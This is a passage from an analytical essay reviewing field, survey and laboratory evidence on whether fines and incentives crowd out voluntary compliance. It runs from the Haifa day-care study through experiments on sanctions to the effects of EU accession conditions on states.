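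They conclude that their data cannot refute either explanation, but other data could. Suppose a contract had stated from the beginning that a child would lose his place after ten late pick-ups, and the centre then added a small fine. Parents would learn nothing new about the worst that could happen, so lateness should not rise if the information explanation is right. If the fine changes the meaning of lateness, parents should still come late more often. A researcher could also ask parents, before and after the fine, what would happen to a family that was late every day and how bad they feel about keeping a teacher waiting, or look at courtesies that no fine covers, such as phoning ahead when the traffic is bad.

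The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If parents only learned that the owner was lenient, they didn't become less considerate, and the owner could reverse the rise in lateness by credibly threatening a harsher penalty. If they stopped thinking of lateness as an imposition on the teacher, such a threat might get them to arrive on time but wouldn't restore their consideration.

### Doubts about the data and a second study

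The Israeli game theorist Ariel Rubinstein doubted that the study had taken place as described, partly because, in his experience, Israelis rarely enforce rules. The blog post *Revenge of the Game Theorist* quotes his complaints that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. He also blamed behavioural economists for publicizing a surprising result without examining it.

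Nick Brown, who is known for finding errors in published research, raised a further doubt on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, in *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024). He pointed out that the number of children in each centre seems to stay the same for twenty weeks, with no new arrivals and no days off sick. A reader reasonably replied that the article gives a single enrolment figure for each centre, which may be the number of registered children. Neither critic has shown that the figures are wrong, and their main complaint is that outsiders could not check them.

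Gneezy and Rustichini responded by repeating the study. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini 2005) covers ten centres over 18 weeks, six with the same 10-shekel fine and four without it. This time they recorded each family's lateness, and the managers agreed to let Rubinstein phone them. One of the researchers also interviewed some randomly chosen parents, who confirmed that they had paid the fines. Lateness stayed flat in the centres without a fine, rose in the centres with one, and rose again after the fine ended.

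The second study makes it less likely that the first result was a fluke, but it is weaker support than an independent replication because the same two economists ran it in the same country with the same fine. They collected data for only three weeks after the fine ended, and they promised a more detailed analysis in their short report. A reader of Gelman's blog noted that the study seems never to have been published.

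In the family records, families who were often late before the fine increased their lateness the most. This fits the information explanation more easily than the idea that a fine destroys a sense of obligation. Families who already tested the limits would have gained most from learning that the limits were lenient. If the fine had destroyed a sense of obligation, one might expect the biggest change among punctual families, who presumably had the most obligation to lose. But the result is not conclusive, because frequently late families may also have had the greatest need for extra time, and may have been holding back out of consideration for the teacher until the fine made them feel they no longer had to.

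### A French town where fines reduced lateness

Asnières-sur-Seine, a town of about 83,000 people near Paris, runs 32 after-school centres that close at half past six. From January 2013 it fined parents who arrived late. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, estimate that late pick-ups fell from 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013, a drop of about 40 percent.

The scheme differed from the one in Haifa in nearly every respect:

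- **Consultation.** A working group of parents, centre directors, councillors and officials spent a year designing the penalties, and the town council approved them by 34 votes to 3, with 7 abstentions.
- **Explanation.** The letter to families emphasized the burden on staff, who had homes and children of their own to get back to, more than the cost to the town.
- **Amount.** The charge was between 1 and 10 euros for each quarter of an hour or part of one, depending on the family's income and size. An hour's delay cost the poorest families 4 euros and the richest 40.
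- **Further consequences.** The town could exclude the children of persistently late parents. It had not yet done so when Deschamps and Pénin wrote, and it did not specify how many delays would lead to exclusion.

The scheme also forgave a family's first delay if it was no longer than 15 minutes, but charged for it retrospectively if the family was late again. This excused a parent whose train had broken down without giving the impression that lateness was free. The working group considered setting the charge for a middle-income band so that an hour's delay would cost more than a nanny. The 10-shekel fine in Haifa was roughly what a babysitter cost, so parents who treated it as a price were getting a fair deal.

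The estimate of 40 percent is rough. Only 11 of the 32 centres had usable records for 2012, and Deschamps and Pénin scaled these up to cover the whole town. The best comparison is between January to May 2012 and the same months of 2013 in those 11 centres, where late pick-ups fell from 271 to 157. Three of the centres recorded an increase, but they were among those that had reported the fewest delays in 2012, so they may have started to keep better records. The study had no comparison town without fines. Recording practices also changed, which could bias the estimate in either direction. Directors in 2012 had little reason to write down every delay, so the true fall may be larger than the recorded one. It may be smaller if directors in 2013 overlooked delays of five minutes to spare families they liked the fine.

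The average delay fell only slightly, from 14 minutes to 12.9. It dropped when the fines began, then rose until by May it exceeded the 2012 average, perhaps because some parents got used to paying. Long delays became less common relative to short ones, as one might expect from a charge that rose with every quarter of an hour. The share of delays over 15 minutes fell from 51 to 40 percent, and the share over 30 minutes from 9 to 6 percent.

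Deschamps and Pénin think the scheme avoided crowding out and may have strengthened parents' sense of obligation, but the fall in lateness cannot establish either claim. Nobody measured what parents thought about the staff before and after, and because the town kept the fines, nobody could see what would happen without them. Deschamps and Pénin acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the consultation and the letter. The Asnières study is therefore good evidence that fines for late parents need not backfire, but only weak evidence about why these fines didn't.

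Parents in Asnières were also more punctual before the fine. They were late for about 0.6 percent of pick-ups, compared with roughly 5 percent in Haifa. The model in *Laws and Norms* predicts that a fine strengthens a norm that nearly everyone already follows. Asnières fits that prediction, but Haifa does not fit it well, since about 95 percent of pick-ups there were also on time.

### Asking people what they would do

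Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020), in *Is a fine still a price?*, tried to reproduce the Haifa result with a survey on MTurk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. They asked respondents to imagine being parents at a day-care centre or, in a separate study, filing a tax return. They randomly assigned each respondent to one of two fines or to a measure that appealed to social norms, then asked what that person would do and why.

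The fines reduced lateness and tax evasion, and respondents expected other people to react in the same way. Respondents returned to their original behaviour when the fines ended. The researchers found little sign that the fines had weakened social motives. The survey could detect such motives, because respondents did react to the appeal to social norms. The fines also did not change respondents' beliefs about unspecified consequences in the way the information explanation predicts.

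This survey is the most direct test so far of the reasons behind the Haifa result, and it supports neither. Its weakness is that people may be bad at predicting their own lateness. A respondent can sincerely say that a fine would make her more careful and then, stuck at work six months later, decide that being late is worth 10 shekels. The survey also recruited people who do small jobs for money, who may be more sensitive to small sums than most parents are. Metcalf and colleagues acknowledge that a survey is not a field experiment. Their results make it harder to believe that any fine on lateness will backfire, but they do not show that the parents in Haifa behaved differently from what the counts suggest.

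An older survey, reported in *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), found the opposite. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of Swiss communities that were possible sites for a nuclear waste repository whether they would accept it in their community, and 50.8 percent said yes. When they repeated the question, adding that the Swiss parliament had decided to compensate the residents, acceptance fell to 24.6 percent. The offers ranged from about $2,200 to $6,500 per person per year, and acceptance was no higher for the larger ones. Deschamps and Pénin cite the survey as evidence that the residents had an environmental conscience that the money displaced.

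The indifference to the amount is what one would expect if the mere offer of money caused the whole drop in support, which Hwang and Bowles call categorical crowding out. The offer may also have worried residents, who might reason that nobody pays $6,500 a year for something harmless, but Frey and Oberholzer-Gee considered this explanation and argued against it. Or people may have first said yes out of politeness or civic pride, then reconsidered when they heard the same question again with money offered. The questions were hypothetical, and an actual cheque might have had a different effect. The money was also compensation for accepting a burden, so even a firm result would be weak evidence about the effects of punishing people who impose one.

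### Payments for forests and vaccines

Agrawal, Chhatre and Gerber (2015), in *Motivational Crowding in Sustainable Development Interventions*, studied a project in northern India that tried to raise villagers' incomes and encourage them to protect forests. The project gave some villagers private economic benefits, involved some in communal activities, and provided information about the environment. The researchers asked participants before and after the project why they thought forests were worth protecting, and compared the changes in their answers with those among similar villagers outside the project.

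Villagers who received private benefits were more likely to replace an environmental reason with an economic one, while those who joined in communal activities were less likely to do so. Agrawal and colleagues describe the crowding out as substantial but conditional. The villagers did not receive benefits at random, so people who were already becoming more interested in money may have sought out the private ones. The comparison with similar villagers outside the project reduces this problem but does not remove it.

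The strength of the Indian study is that it recorded people's reasons, which are the subject of the theory. In the day-care studies, researchers counted late parents and guessed at their reasons. However, a villager who says that he protects the forest for its economic value may protect it just as well as before. His new reason would become a problem if the benefits stopped, or if someone offered him more for the timber.

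During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers measured both conduct and attitudes. In a randomized trial in Sweden, published in 2021, Pol Campos-Mercade and colleagues offered some people 200 kronor, about $24, to get a first vaccine dose within 30 days. The offer raised the vaccination rate by 4.2 percentage points, from 71.6 percent. Many people had feared that payment would make the vaccine look dangerous or teach people to expect money for doing their duty.

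Florian Schneider and several of the same researchers looked for such harm in a 2023 *Nature* paper, *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences*. They used official records to check whether people offered money for their first dose were less willing to get later doses without payment. They also surveyed people about their morals, their trust and their views on the vaccine's safety. They found no negative effects and could rule out even small ones. In a second study, telling some Americans that state governments were paying people to get vaccinated did no harm either.

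The later doses are a rare direct test of lasting damage because they show what people do after an incentive has ended. In the Swedish trial, the loss that persisted after withdrawal (K′ in the algebra at the beginning) was close to zero. This result is limited because getting vaccinated protects the person who does it, takes an hour or two, and is done only a few times, so there was little habit to erode. Payment may also do more harm where people distrust whoever is paying. In a 2021 trial, Tom Chang and colleagues offered $10 or $50 to unvaccinated members of a California health plan for people on low incomes. The offers did not raise vaccination overall, and vaccination fell among some groups, including people over 40. The payments may have caused these declines, but researchers who compare many subgroups will find some declines by chance.

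A more basic limit is that these payments were rewards. A person who gets $24 for a vaccination has no reason to feel accused. According to research by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, which Deschamps and Pénin cite, punishments are more likely than rewards to damage people's other motives. If that is right, the fact that paying people to get vaccinated did no harm does not show that fining them for refusing would have been harmless.

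### What distinguishes the cases of backfire

The clearest cases of backfire are the two day-care studies in Haifa and the Swiss survey. The size of an incentive does not by itself explain which ones backfire. The Swiss offers were worth thousands of dollars a year and lowered acceptance, while a $24 payment in Sweden raised vaccination. A popular explanation is nonetheless that small incentives backfire and large ones work. Gneezy and Rustichini suggested as much about fines, noting that many American day-care centres announce at the start of the year a large charge that rises with the length of the delay. Few parents there seem to be late, they wrote, although they had not studied the question.

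Fines had opposite effects in Haifa and Asnières, although compliance was already high in both places. The initial level of compliance therefore doesn't explain the difference either.

The effect of an incentive seems to depend more on what people can learn from it. In Haifa the contract did not specify what would happen to late parents, and the fine introduced a modest charge without explanation. For the Swiss residents, the offer of payment was new information that might have made the repository look more dangerous, or their consent look like something for sale. In Asnières parents were told how lateness harmed staff, and the threat of exclusion showed them that they could face more than a bill. Swedes had already heard a great deal about the vaccine from their government and doctors, so a small payment could not tell them much about it. If this pattern is right, a penalty is most likely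 to backfire when it is the clearest sign people have had of how serious the act is, and it suggests that the act is not very serious.

This pattern comes from comparing a handful of studies after their results were known, and the studies differ in many other ways, including country, decade and whether they observed behaviour at all. A better test would introduce the 10-shekel fine in three randomly chosen groups of centres: by itself, with a letter about the teachers' evenings, and with a warning that persistently late families could lose their place. None of these studies did that. The evidence that a fine can reduce compliance in real life still comes mainly from one pair of researchers studying parents who collected their children late, which is a narrow base for predicting how a company will respond to a regulator.

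## Laboratory and survey experiments on sanctions

Experimenters set the payoffs in their games, so they can calculate what a purely selfish player would do with and without a penalty, and compare that with what real players do. If a penalty increases cooperation by less than the calculation predicts, the shortfall is an estimate of crowding out. The owner of a day-care centre cannot make this comparison, having no way to tell how often a parent who cared only about money would be late. Experimenters can also assign penalties at random, and introduce and remove them within an hour.

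### How often experiments find crowding out

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, collected every experiment by economists they could find that tests the separability assumption. The 50 experiments involved more than 26,000 people from 36 countries, although 11,379 of them were in a single Swiss study of student donations. They list 35 experiments under crowding out, one of which also shows crowding in, and 15 under crowding in.

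Bowles and Polanía-Reyes sort the crowding-out experiments by four possible causes. In 49 percent of all the studies, the incentive may have made self-interest seem acceptable in that situation. In 29 percent it may have made the person who imposed it look bad, for example greedy or distrustful. In 25 percent it may have threatened people's sense of autonomy, and in 18 percent it may have changed the preferences they learned. The shares overlap because many results fit more than one cause. Few researchers had designed their experiments to separate the causes, so Bowles and Polanía-Reyes treat the sorting as provisional.

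The ratio of 35 to 15 does not mean that penalties weaken commitment 70 percent of the time. The games are about sharing and cooperation, so players usually have some goodwill to lose. Researchers and journals also like surprising results. Many of the experiments did not test a penalty. In one, players became less generous when the experimenters called the game an "exchange" between buyers and sellers. Crowding in appeared more often in games with more than three players. That pattern may be more useful for a treaty, because these games resemble public policy more closely than a bargain between two people does.

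Psychologists had been arguing about rewards for much longer. In 1999 Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 experiments, in many of which people worked on something enjoyable, such as a puzzle, with or without a reward, and researchers then watched whether they carried on when they were free to stop. People who had expected money or a prize carried on less, and people who had received praise carried on more. Judy Cameron, David Pierce and Robert Eisenberger disputed this reading, arguing that rewards do harm only under narrow conditions that are easy to avoid. The two sides were closer than their dispute suggested. Feldman (2011) points out in *The Complexity of Disentangling Intrinsic and Extrinsic Compliance Motivations* that Deci accepts that rewards often strengthen motivation, depending on the relationship between the people involved and on what they say when they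 give the reward. Neither side was studying punishment, and few people obey rules because they enjoy doing so.

### Estimating the loss

The estimates that Hwang and Bowles use for the fixed (categorical) and growing (marginal) parts of crowding out are based on data from *Relative rewards within team-based compensation* (Irlenbusch and Ruchala, 2008). In that experiment, 192 German students decided how much to contribute to a team project. Part of each contribution came back to the contributor, so even a selfish player would have given 25 units. In some teams the highest contributor won a bonus of 12 or 60. The column on separability adds the 12.04 units that players gave beyond self-interest when there was no bonus.

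| Bonus | Selfish player would give | Expected if separability held | Players gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 37.04 | 37.04 |
| 12 | 30 | 42.04 | 38.27 |
| 60 | 50 | 62.04 | 53.12 |

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes first compare the two bonuses. Contributions were 14.85 units higher with a bonus of 60 than with a bonus of 12, a rise of 0.31 per unit of bonus. A selfish player's contribution would have risen by 20 units, or 0.42 per unit. They therefore estimate marginal crowding out at 26 percent, the amount by which the bonus's marginal effect fell short of its effect on a selfish player.

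To estimate categorical crowding out, they extend the line through these two points back to a bonus of zero, where it reaches 34.55 units. Players with no bonus actually gave 37.04. The difference of 2.49 units is 21 percent of the 12.04 units that players had given for unselfish reasons.

The 21 percent estimate of the categorical loss assumes a straight-line response to the bonus, which may not be correct. If small bonuses have more effect per unit than large ones, the loss is larger. If they have less, it is smaller and may be zero. The result for the large bonus does not depend on this assumption. That bonus raised contributions by 43 percent, but players still gave only about 3 units more than a selfish player would, a difference that was not statistically significant, so most of the voluntary contribution had gone.

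The bonus also made teammates rivals, because only the highest contributor could win it, and Irlenbusch and Ruchala attribute the loss to this competition. In a later experiment with teams of mixed ability, Dutcher (2024, *Do competitive bonuses ruin cooperation in heterogeneous teams*) found that competitive bonuses generally did worse than rewards without competition, and that the extra effort from a larger bonus did not make up for the help teammates stopped giving each other. A fine that applies equally to everyone who falls short does not create this rivalry, so the 21 and 26 percent figures may be poor guides to its effect.

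Juan Camilo Cárdenas found almost the opposite pattern when he studied fines in rural Colombia. Villagers played a game in which each decided how much to take from a shared resource. With no fine, they took 44 percent less than selfish players would have. With a small fine, they took 55 percent less than selfish players who faced that fine, so their restraint increased by a quarter. A larger fine made almost no further difference. Cárdenas concludes that the fine worked as a signal that the resource belonged to everyone and hardly at all as a cost. But the experimenters also announced the level of use that would be best for the group, which may have caused some of the improvement. Villagers who could talk to each other and faced no fine showed more restraint than those under either fine.

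### Fines that turn an ethical choice into a business one

Several experiments are closer to the problem of an agreement with weak enforcement. In *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation*, Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999) asked people to imagine that they were managers in an industry whose members had agreed to clean up their smokestack emissions, at a cost to each firm. In two studies, people who faced weak inspections and fines cooperated less than people who faced none. The second study suggested that the sanction changed how people saw the choice. Those who faced no fine tended to see it as an ethical decision, while those who faced one tended to see it as a business decision, in which a small chance of a small fine was worth risking.

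The explanation implies that a heavy fine could restore cooperation, since people who weigh costs will respond if the fine is large enough. The evidence about how people saw the decision is weaker than the evidence about what they chose, because someone who has decided to cheat has a reason to describe the choice as a business decision.

Later work supports the link between how people frame a decision and how they behave. Rees, Tenbrunsel and Diekmann (2022), in *It's Just Business*, showed that putting people in a business frame changed how willing they were to misrepresent facts. People thinking about business paid more attention to costs and benefits and less to other people, and when the researchers altered these habits of thought directly, misrepresentation rose or fell accordingly. If that is right, a fine with a clear statement of whom the violation hurts might not have the effect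 that Tenbrunsel and Messick found.

The design of a sanction can also reverse the effect. In a dissertation, Sooy found that managers were more likely to see a decision as an ethical one when sanctions targeted the firm or placed the fault on the managers themselves. Adding fault to a sanction that already targeted the firm had no further effect. This is a single study, but it tested the same idea as Tenbrunsel and Messick and got a different result.

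### Threats and distrust between two people

In 2003 the economists Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach published an experiment in which 238 German students played a trust game. One player, the investor, sent money to another, the trustee. The experimenter tripled it, and the trustee decided how much to return. The investor also said how much he wanted back. In one version he could threaten the trustee with a fixed fine for returning less, or let the trustee see that he had chosen not to.

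For any given investment, trustees returned less to investors who threatened the fine, and more to investors who could have threatened it but did not. Only a third of investors chose not to threaten it, and they earned 50 percent more than those who did.

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes note that the harm depended on how much the investor demanded. When the investor demanded most of the joint gain, trustees who faced no threat of a fine returned 60 percent of what they could have kept. Trustees threatened with a fine returned 22 percent, and almost half of them returned nothing and paid the fine. When the demand left the trustee with at least half of the gain, the threat made no significant difference.

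Trustees may have resented a greedy investor who backed his demand with a threat, or they may have noticed that paying a fixed fine was cheaper than meeting a large demand. An experiment by Daniel Houser and colleagues with 532 American students helps to separate these explanations. In some of their games the investor chose the fine, and in others the experimenters assigned it. In both cases, fines reduced the amount trustees returned when the demand was high relative to the fine, which suggests that resentment of the investor did not cause all the harm. The result also suggests that a regulator takes a risk by combining a demanding rule with a small fine, even when nobody doubts its motives.

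Some of these experiments included executives. Fehr and John List ran the trust game with students and with 126 chief executives in Costa Rica. The two players together earned most when the investor could have threatened a fine but did not, and least when he threatened one. Iris Bohnet and Yael Baytelman found that the effect of possible punishment varied among 353 senior executives in the United States. Those who had been generous in a separate game returned less when punishment was possible, which fits the theory that only actors who already have some commitment can lose it.

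Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld studied a requirement rather than a fine. In their game, played by 804 Swiss students, an agent has 120 units and decides how many to give up for a principal, who receives two for each. Before the agent decides, the principal can impose a minimum. This would benefit a principal facing a selfish agent, who would give exactly the minimum if one were imposed and nothing otherwise. More than half of the agents responded to the minimum by giving no more than it required. Principals who imposed the lowest minimum earned about half as much as those who left the agent free, and those who imposed the middle one earned about a third less. Most agents agreed afterwards that imposing a minimum was a sign of distrust, and the principals who did so had in fact expected much less of them.

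Falk and Kosfeld called this loss the hidden cost of control. Later researchers have found the loss more reliably than they have found that control backfires overall. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, failed to replicate the result for the middle minimum. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, ran the games with the low and middle minimums four more times, with 476 students. They largely confirmed that some agents give less when controlled, but the loss was usually too small to cancel the gain from agents who would otherwise have given little or nothing.

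The same behaviour can produce both results. In an invented example, four agents in ten would give nothing if left free and the other six would give 30 units each, an average of 18. A minimum of 10 forces the four to give 10. If three of the six generous agents also drop to 10, the average falls to 16. If only one of them does, it rises to 20. Some generous agents resent the minimum and give less in both cases, but the average falls only when enough of them do.

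Few people have tried to settle the question since then. In August 2026, FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, listed only the study by Ziegelmeyer and colleagues, with a "mixed" outcome. The atlas does not include the failed attempt of 2007.

Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also found evidence that hypothetical questions can exaggerate crowding out. They gave their students Falk and Kosfeld's questionnaire, which asks people how motivated they would be in imaginary jobs. The answers resembled those in the original study, although the students' behavior in the game did not. They then ran the game with another 228 people, who received a flat fee whatever they chose, and this time the hidden costs clearly outweighed the benefits of control. People seem to show more resentment of control when neither resentment nor generosity affects their pay. This is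 a reason to discount the survey about the Swiss nuclear waste repository, although hypothetical questions do not always exaggerate crowding out, and the MTurk survey on lateness found hardly any.

### When the players punish each other

Treaty members usually have to enforce their own treaty, so games in which players punish each other may be a better model of a treaty than games with a boss or an investor. In an experiment that Fehr and Gächter published in 2000, players contributed to a group project, saw what everyone had given, and could pay to reduce each other's earnings. Punishing costs money and helps the rest of the group, so a selfish player would leave it to someone else. Many players punished anyway, and those who had contributed little gave more in later rounds.

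Fear of losing money could explain some of this without any change in motives, but at least part of the effect of punishment by peers probably comes from shame or something like it. David Masclet and colleagues found that players who could only express disapproval, without affecting anyone's earnings, raised contributions about as much as players who could impose fines. In Zimbabwe, Abigail Barr found that villagers contributed more once others could hear what they had given and criticize it. Players who cared only about money would ignore such criticism. If shame explains part of the effect, the sanction strengthens a social motive instead of weakening it.

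Benedikt Herrmann and colleagues ran the game with 1,120 students in 16 places around the world. Peer punishment increased cooperation, but in many places it left players poorer on average, because they spent money on it and some punished the most generous contributors. Punishing generous players was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. Those players gave less after being punished, apparently out of anger.

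Punishment can increase cooperation even among people who do not face it. Mizuho Shinada and Toshio Yamagishi told some players that others would be punished for not cooperating. These players cooperated more, although they faced no penalty themselves. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes take this to mean that the players wanted to cooperate but did not want others to take advantage of them. A penalty can therefore support commitment by removing the fear of being the only one who keeps the agreement. The day-care parents had no such fear, because they lost nothing when another parent was late.

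The effect of a penalty also depends on whether the players choose it. Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld found that a mild fine did not significantly raise Swiss students' contributions when the experimenter imposed it, but that compliance was much better when the players had chosen it in a referendum. The players may have inferred from the vote that the others disapproved of free riding. They may also have inferred that the others intended to contribute, in which case the fine itself did little.

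Carlos Rodriguez-Sickert and colleagues let groups of rural Colombians accept or reject a fine. Groups that rejected it cooperated at a high level at first, perhaps because turning it down seemed to affirm that they did not need it, but their cooperation gradually broke down. Even a low fine was enough to prevent that. Someone who saw only the first few rounds would have thought the fine unnecessary. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes suggest that without a fine, cooperative players can only express their anger at free riders by contributing less themselves, which hurts everyone. A fine punishes free riders without cooperators having to contribute less.

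The results are less encouraging when the person who punishes is an outsider. A team of anthropologists and economists ran two games in 15 societies, including hunter-gatherers, factory workers in Ghana and American students. In the first, one player divided a sum of money between himself and a passive recipient. In the second, an onlooker could pay to fine him for an ungenerous division. The threat of a fine made divisions significantly more generous in only two societies, and significantly less generous in four. In Accra, where onlookers fined 41 percent of the players, players gave 30 percent less than in the game with no onlooker.

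Muslims and Christians gave 23 percent more than people with no world religion when there was no onlooker. With an onlooker, this difference almost disappeared, which is some evidence that the prospect of a fine made religious teaching seem irrelevant. But everyone played the games in the same order, with the fines last, so some of the decline may be due to what people learned in the earlier rounds.

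### After the sanction ends

Experimenters can also test for a lasting loss by removing the sanction and letting people play on. Laetitia Mulder and colleagues did this in three experiments published in 2006. After the sanction was removed, people who had played under it trusted the others less than people who had never played under one did. The explanation is that players attribute each other's good conduct to the fine, so they have no reason to expect good conduct once the fine is gone. The sanction also reduced cooperation where trust had initially been high.

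Other experiments with shared pools also found a change in behaviour, with lower contributions after an intervention ended. Josef Falkinger and colleagues used a scheme that rewarded high contributors and penalized low ones. After they withdrew it, players gave 26 percent less than players who had never experienced it. Andrew Reeson and John Tisdell required Australian students to contribute a minimum for four rounds. When they dropped the requirement, contributions were 20 percent lower than before it was introduced. Falkinger's comparison is more convincing because contributions in these games often decline over time even without intervention.

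*Crowding-out the in-group bias* (Hargreaves Heap, Levi and Ramalingam, 2020) found that a fine crowded out voluntary behaviour only temporarily. The researchers randomly assigned people to a yellow or a green group and asked them to divide money with a member of each. In the second phase, they fined some players who did not give more to their own group than to the other. Players who already favoured their own group had nothing to gain from changing, but they became less biased, mainly by giving their own group less. The fine failed to increase total bias, and the crowding out disappeared when the researchers removed the fine.

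The experiments may have produced different results because players depend on each other in some and not in others. Someone dividing a sum of money does not need to trust the recipient, so a sanction cannot lower his expectations of what the recipient will do. Players contributing to a common pool do need to trust each other, and trust takes time to rebuild. If this explanation is right, a lapsed penalty would do more lasting harm when each party keeps its commitment because it expects the others to keep theirs than when it would keep its commitment regardless. This is only a guess from a handful of studies, none of which compared the two kinds of game directly.

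### Enforcement and trust in government

Researchers can use surveys to ask about real policies and to reach people who don't take part in laboratory experiments. Towards the end of Germany's first COVID-19 lockdown in 2020, Katrin Schmelz asked 4,799 people whether they would support various measures if the measures were voluntary and if the government enforced them. A substantial share supported the measures less if they were enforced. This reaction was rare for masks and common for vaccination and a contact-tracing app.

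The reaction was less common among people who trusted the government and the information it provided. It was also less common among people who had grown up in East Germany, which suggests that past experience of coercion affects how people respond to it. Schmelz concluded that compulsion would be unwise for some measures and essential for others, depending on how much opposition it would cause and how important it was for nearly everyone to comply.

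The survey measured support, not compliance. Someone who objects to compulsory vaccination may still get vaccinated. The questions were also hypothetical, and the flat-fee version of the control game gives reason for caution about answers that have no consequences for the respondent. Differences in opposition between measures and between people are more informative than its overall level, since a general tendency to exaggerate would not by itself explain why people objected to a tracing app but accepted masks. But people who trust the government differ in many other ways from those who do not, so the survey cannot show that raising trust would reduce opposition.

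In 2005 and 2006, Jeremy Ginges and colleagues asked Jewish settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students how they would feel if their leaders compromised on issues such as Jerusalem. About half of each group treated their side's claims as sacred values. These people were angrier, and more supportive of violence, when the compromise came with money for their own side. The money was a reward for giving something up, so the result is only weak evidence about fines, but it shows that a material inducement can provoke resistance in politics as well as in a game between students.

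### From the laboratory to the world outside

Game results can be poor forecasts of behavior outside the laboratory. In the game where one player decides how much of a sum of money to give a stranger, more than 60 percent of players usually give something, and the average gift is about a fifth of the total. Few people give a fifth of the cash they are carrying to a stranger on the street. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes list several reasons for caution. Players know that a researcher is watching them, they usually cannot identify or talk to their partners, and they have chosen to take part. The games are also designed to give generosity a role that it may not have in a competitive market.

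Bowles and Polanía-Reyes nevertheless have good evidence that behavior in the games reflects behavior outside them. Shrimp fishermen in Brazil cut holes in the bottom of their traps so that young shrimp can escape. Larger holes preserve the stock for everyone but reduce the fisherman's own catch, and fishermen who were more cooperative in an experimental game cut larger holes. In Ethiopia, groups of herders planted more trees in their shared forests if more of their members had cooperated in a game when others did. Students also don't seem to be unusually public-spirited, since most comparisons find them less so than other adults.

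But these validation studies show only that players who cooperate in the laboratory also cooperate elsewhere. None shows that people whose goodwill shrinks under a fine in the laboratory also lose goodwill under a real one, which is the evidence needed to confirm crowding out.

The money at stake in these experiments is usually small, perhaps a day's wages at most, and a penalty that can ruin someone may have effects that they cannot reveal. The players also act for themselves, without having to justify their choices to a board or a minister, and the games include no one in charge of compliance who would gain influence as penalties increase.

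The most serious limit of these experiments may be how short they are. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes compare acquiring new preferences to acquiring an accent, which happens slowly and mostly early in life. Experiments that last a few hours cannot follow that process, so they could understate or overstate the harm a penalty does. They would miss the harm if a penalty slowly eroded good habits as older employees retired, and they would exaggerate it if people felt insulted by a penalty on the first day but got used to it within a month.

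## States under sanctions, membership conditions and fines

The people who lost goodwill in these experiments were deciding for themselves, mostly with small sums of their own money. In a government, ministers don't pay fines personally, officials change jobs every few years, and lawyers and budget staff review important decisions. A sceptic can add that a state has no conscience, so a penalty can only change its costs and benefits. If so, the separability assumption could fail for parents and students but still hold for governments.

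The sceptic is wrong only if something keeps governments to a norm when they expect no reward or penalty. Officials' moral convictions might do this. A military lawyer who thinks torture is wrong will object to it whatever the treaty says. A trade penalty could reduce her influence without changing her mind, by moving the decision to the trade ministry, where staff ask what a breach would cost.

Sanctions can also undermine domestic campaigners. Van Aaken and Simsek point out in *Rewarding in International Law* that governments use sanctions to portray foreigners as hostile and blame them for economic trouble. A public threat makes it hard for a government to claim afterwards that it acted voluntarily, and it can make a local campaign against child labour look like a foreign demand. But outside pressure can help campaigners too. Julia Grauvogel, Amanda Licht and Christian von Soest found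 that threats of sanctions can set off protests against the threatened government.

The last candidate is national standing, which requires the fewest assumptions about psychology. A foreign ministry may want its country to be known for obeying the law simply because that reputation helps in negotiations. The country gets less credit for complying if everyone knows it did so to avoid a penalty.

Goodman and Jinks argue that the pressure acts on officials and citizens, not on the state as such. They answer the sceptic with patterns in the behaviour of whole states that are hard to explain by material interest. For example, the political scientist Martha Finnemore found that governments set up science policy agencies after the UN body UNESCO promoted the idea, whether or not they had much science to manage. This is good evidence that states conform, but it does not show that a penalty would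 make them stop. Goodman and Jinks also accept that the mechanisms often reinforce each other, and *Social Mechanisms to Promote International Human Rights* treats the order in which outsiders apply them as a further question.

van Aaken and Simsek defend a shortcut, which is to apply findings about individuals directly to states. Small groups of people take most of the decisions that international law attributes to a state, and groups are not reliably more rational than individuals. Economists who model states as rational take the same shortcut, with less support from the laboratory. There is some direct evidence too. Jean Galbraith found that the way a treaty frames its optional clauses affects which ones states accept, which should not happen if governments only weighed costs and benefits. These are good reasons not to dismiss the experiments. They do not tell anyone how large crowding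 out is in a ministry, and for that one has to look at what states have done.

### Joining the European Union

The eastern enlargement of the European Union is the closest state-level parallel to the Haifa study, because a large incentive was in place for years and then mostly disappeared on a known date. Ten countries joined in 2004, eight of them formerly communist, and Bulgaria and Romania followed in 2007. Each had to adopt the Union's existing law before joining.

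The prospect of membership seems to have been a powerful incentive. Judith Kelley (2004), in *International Actors on the Domestic Scene*, studied policy on ethnic minorities in Latvia, Estonia, Slovakia and Romania. She found that argument and social pressure alone rarely changed policy where domestic opposition was strong, and that most changes came when membership depended on them. Frank Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier (2004), in *Governance by Conditionality*, likewise concluded that candidates adopted EU rules mainly because of the promised reward, provided it was credible and the burden at home was bearable.

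Joining the EU removed the threat of exclusion. Sedelmeier (2009) mentions other reasons to expect poor compliance. The new members had taken no part in writing EU law, so they had no chance to reduce the burden it placed on them, and they had built the necessary administration from scratch after communism. In the algebra used earlier, separability predicts that compliance would fall back to its original level, C, plus the effect of any remaining incentives. Crowding out predicts a further fall, because officials who had passed laws to get in would have lost some of their other reasons for keeping them.

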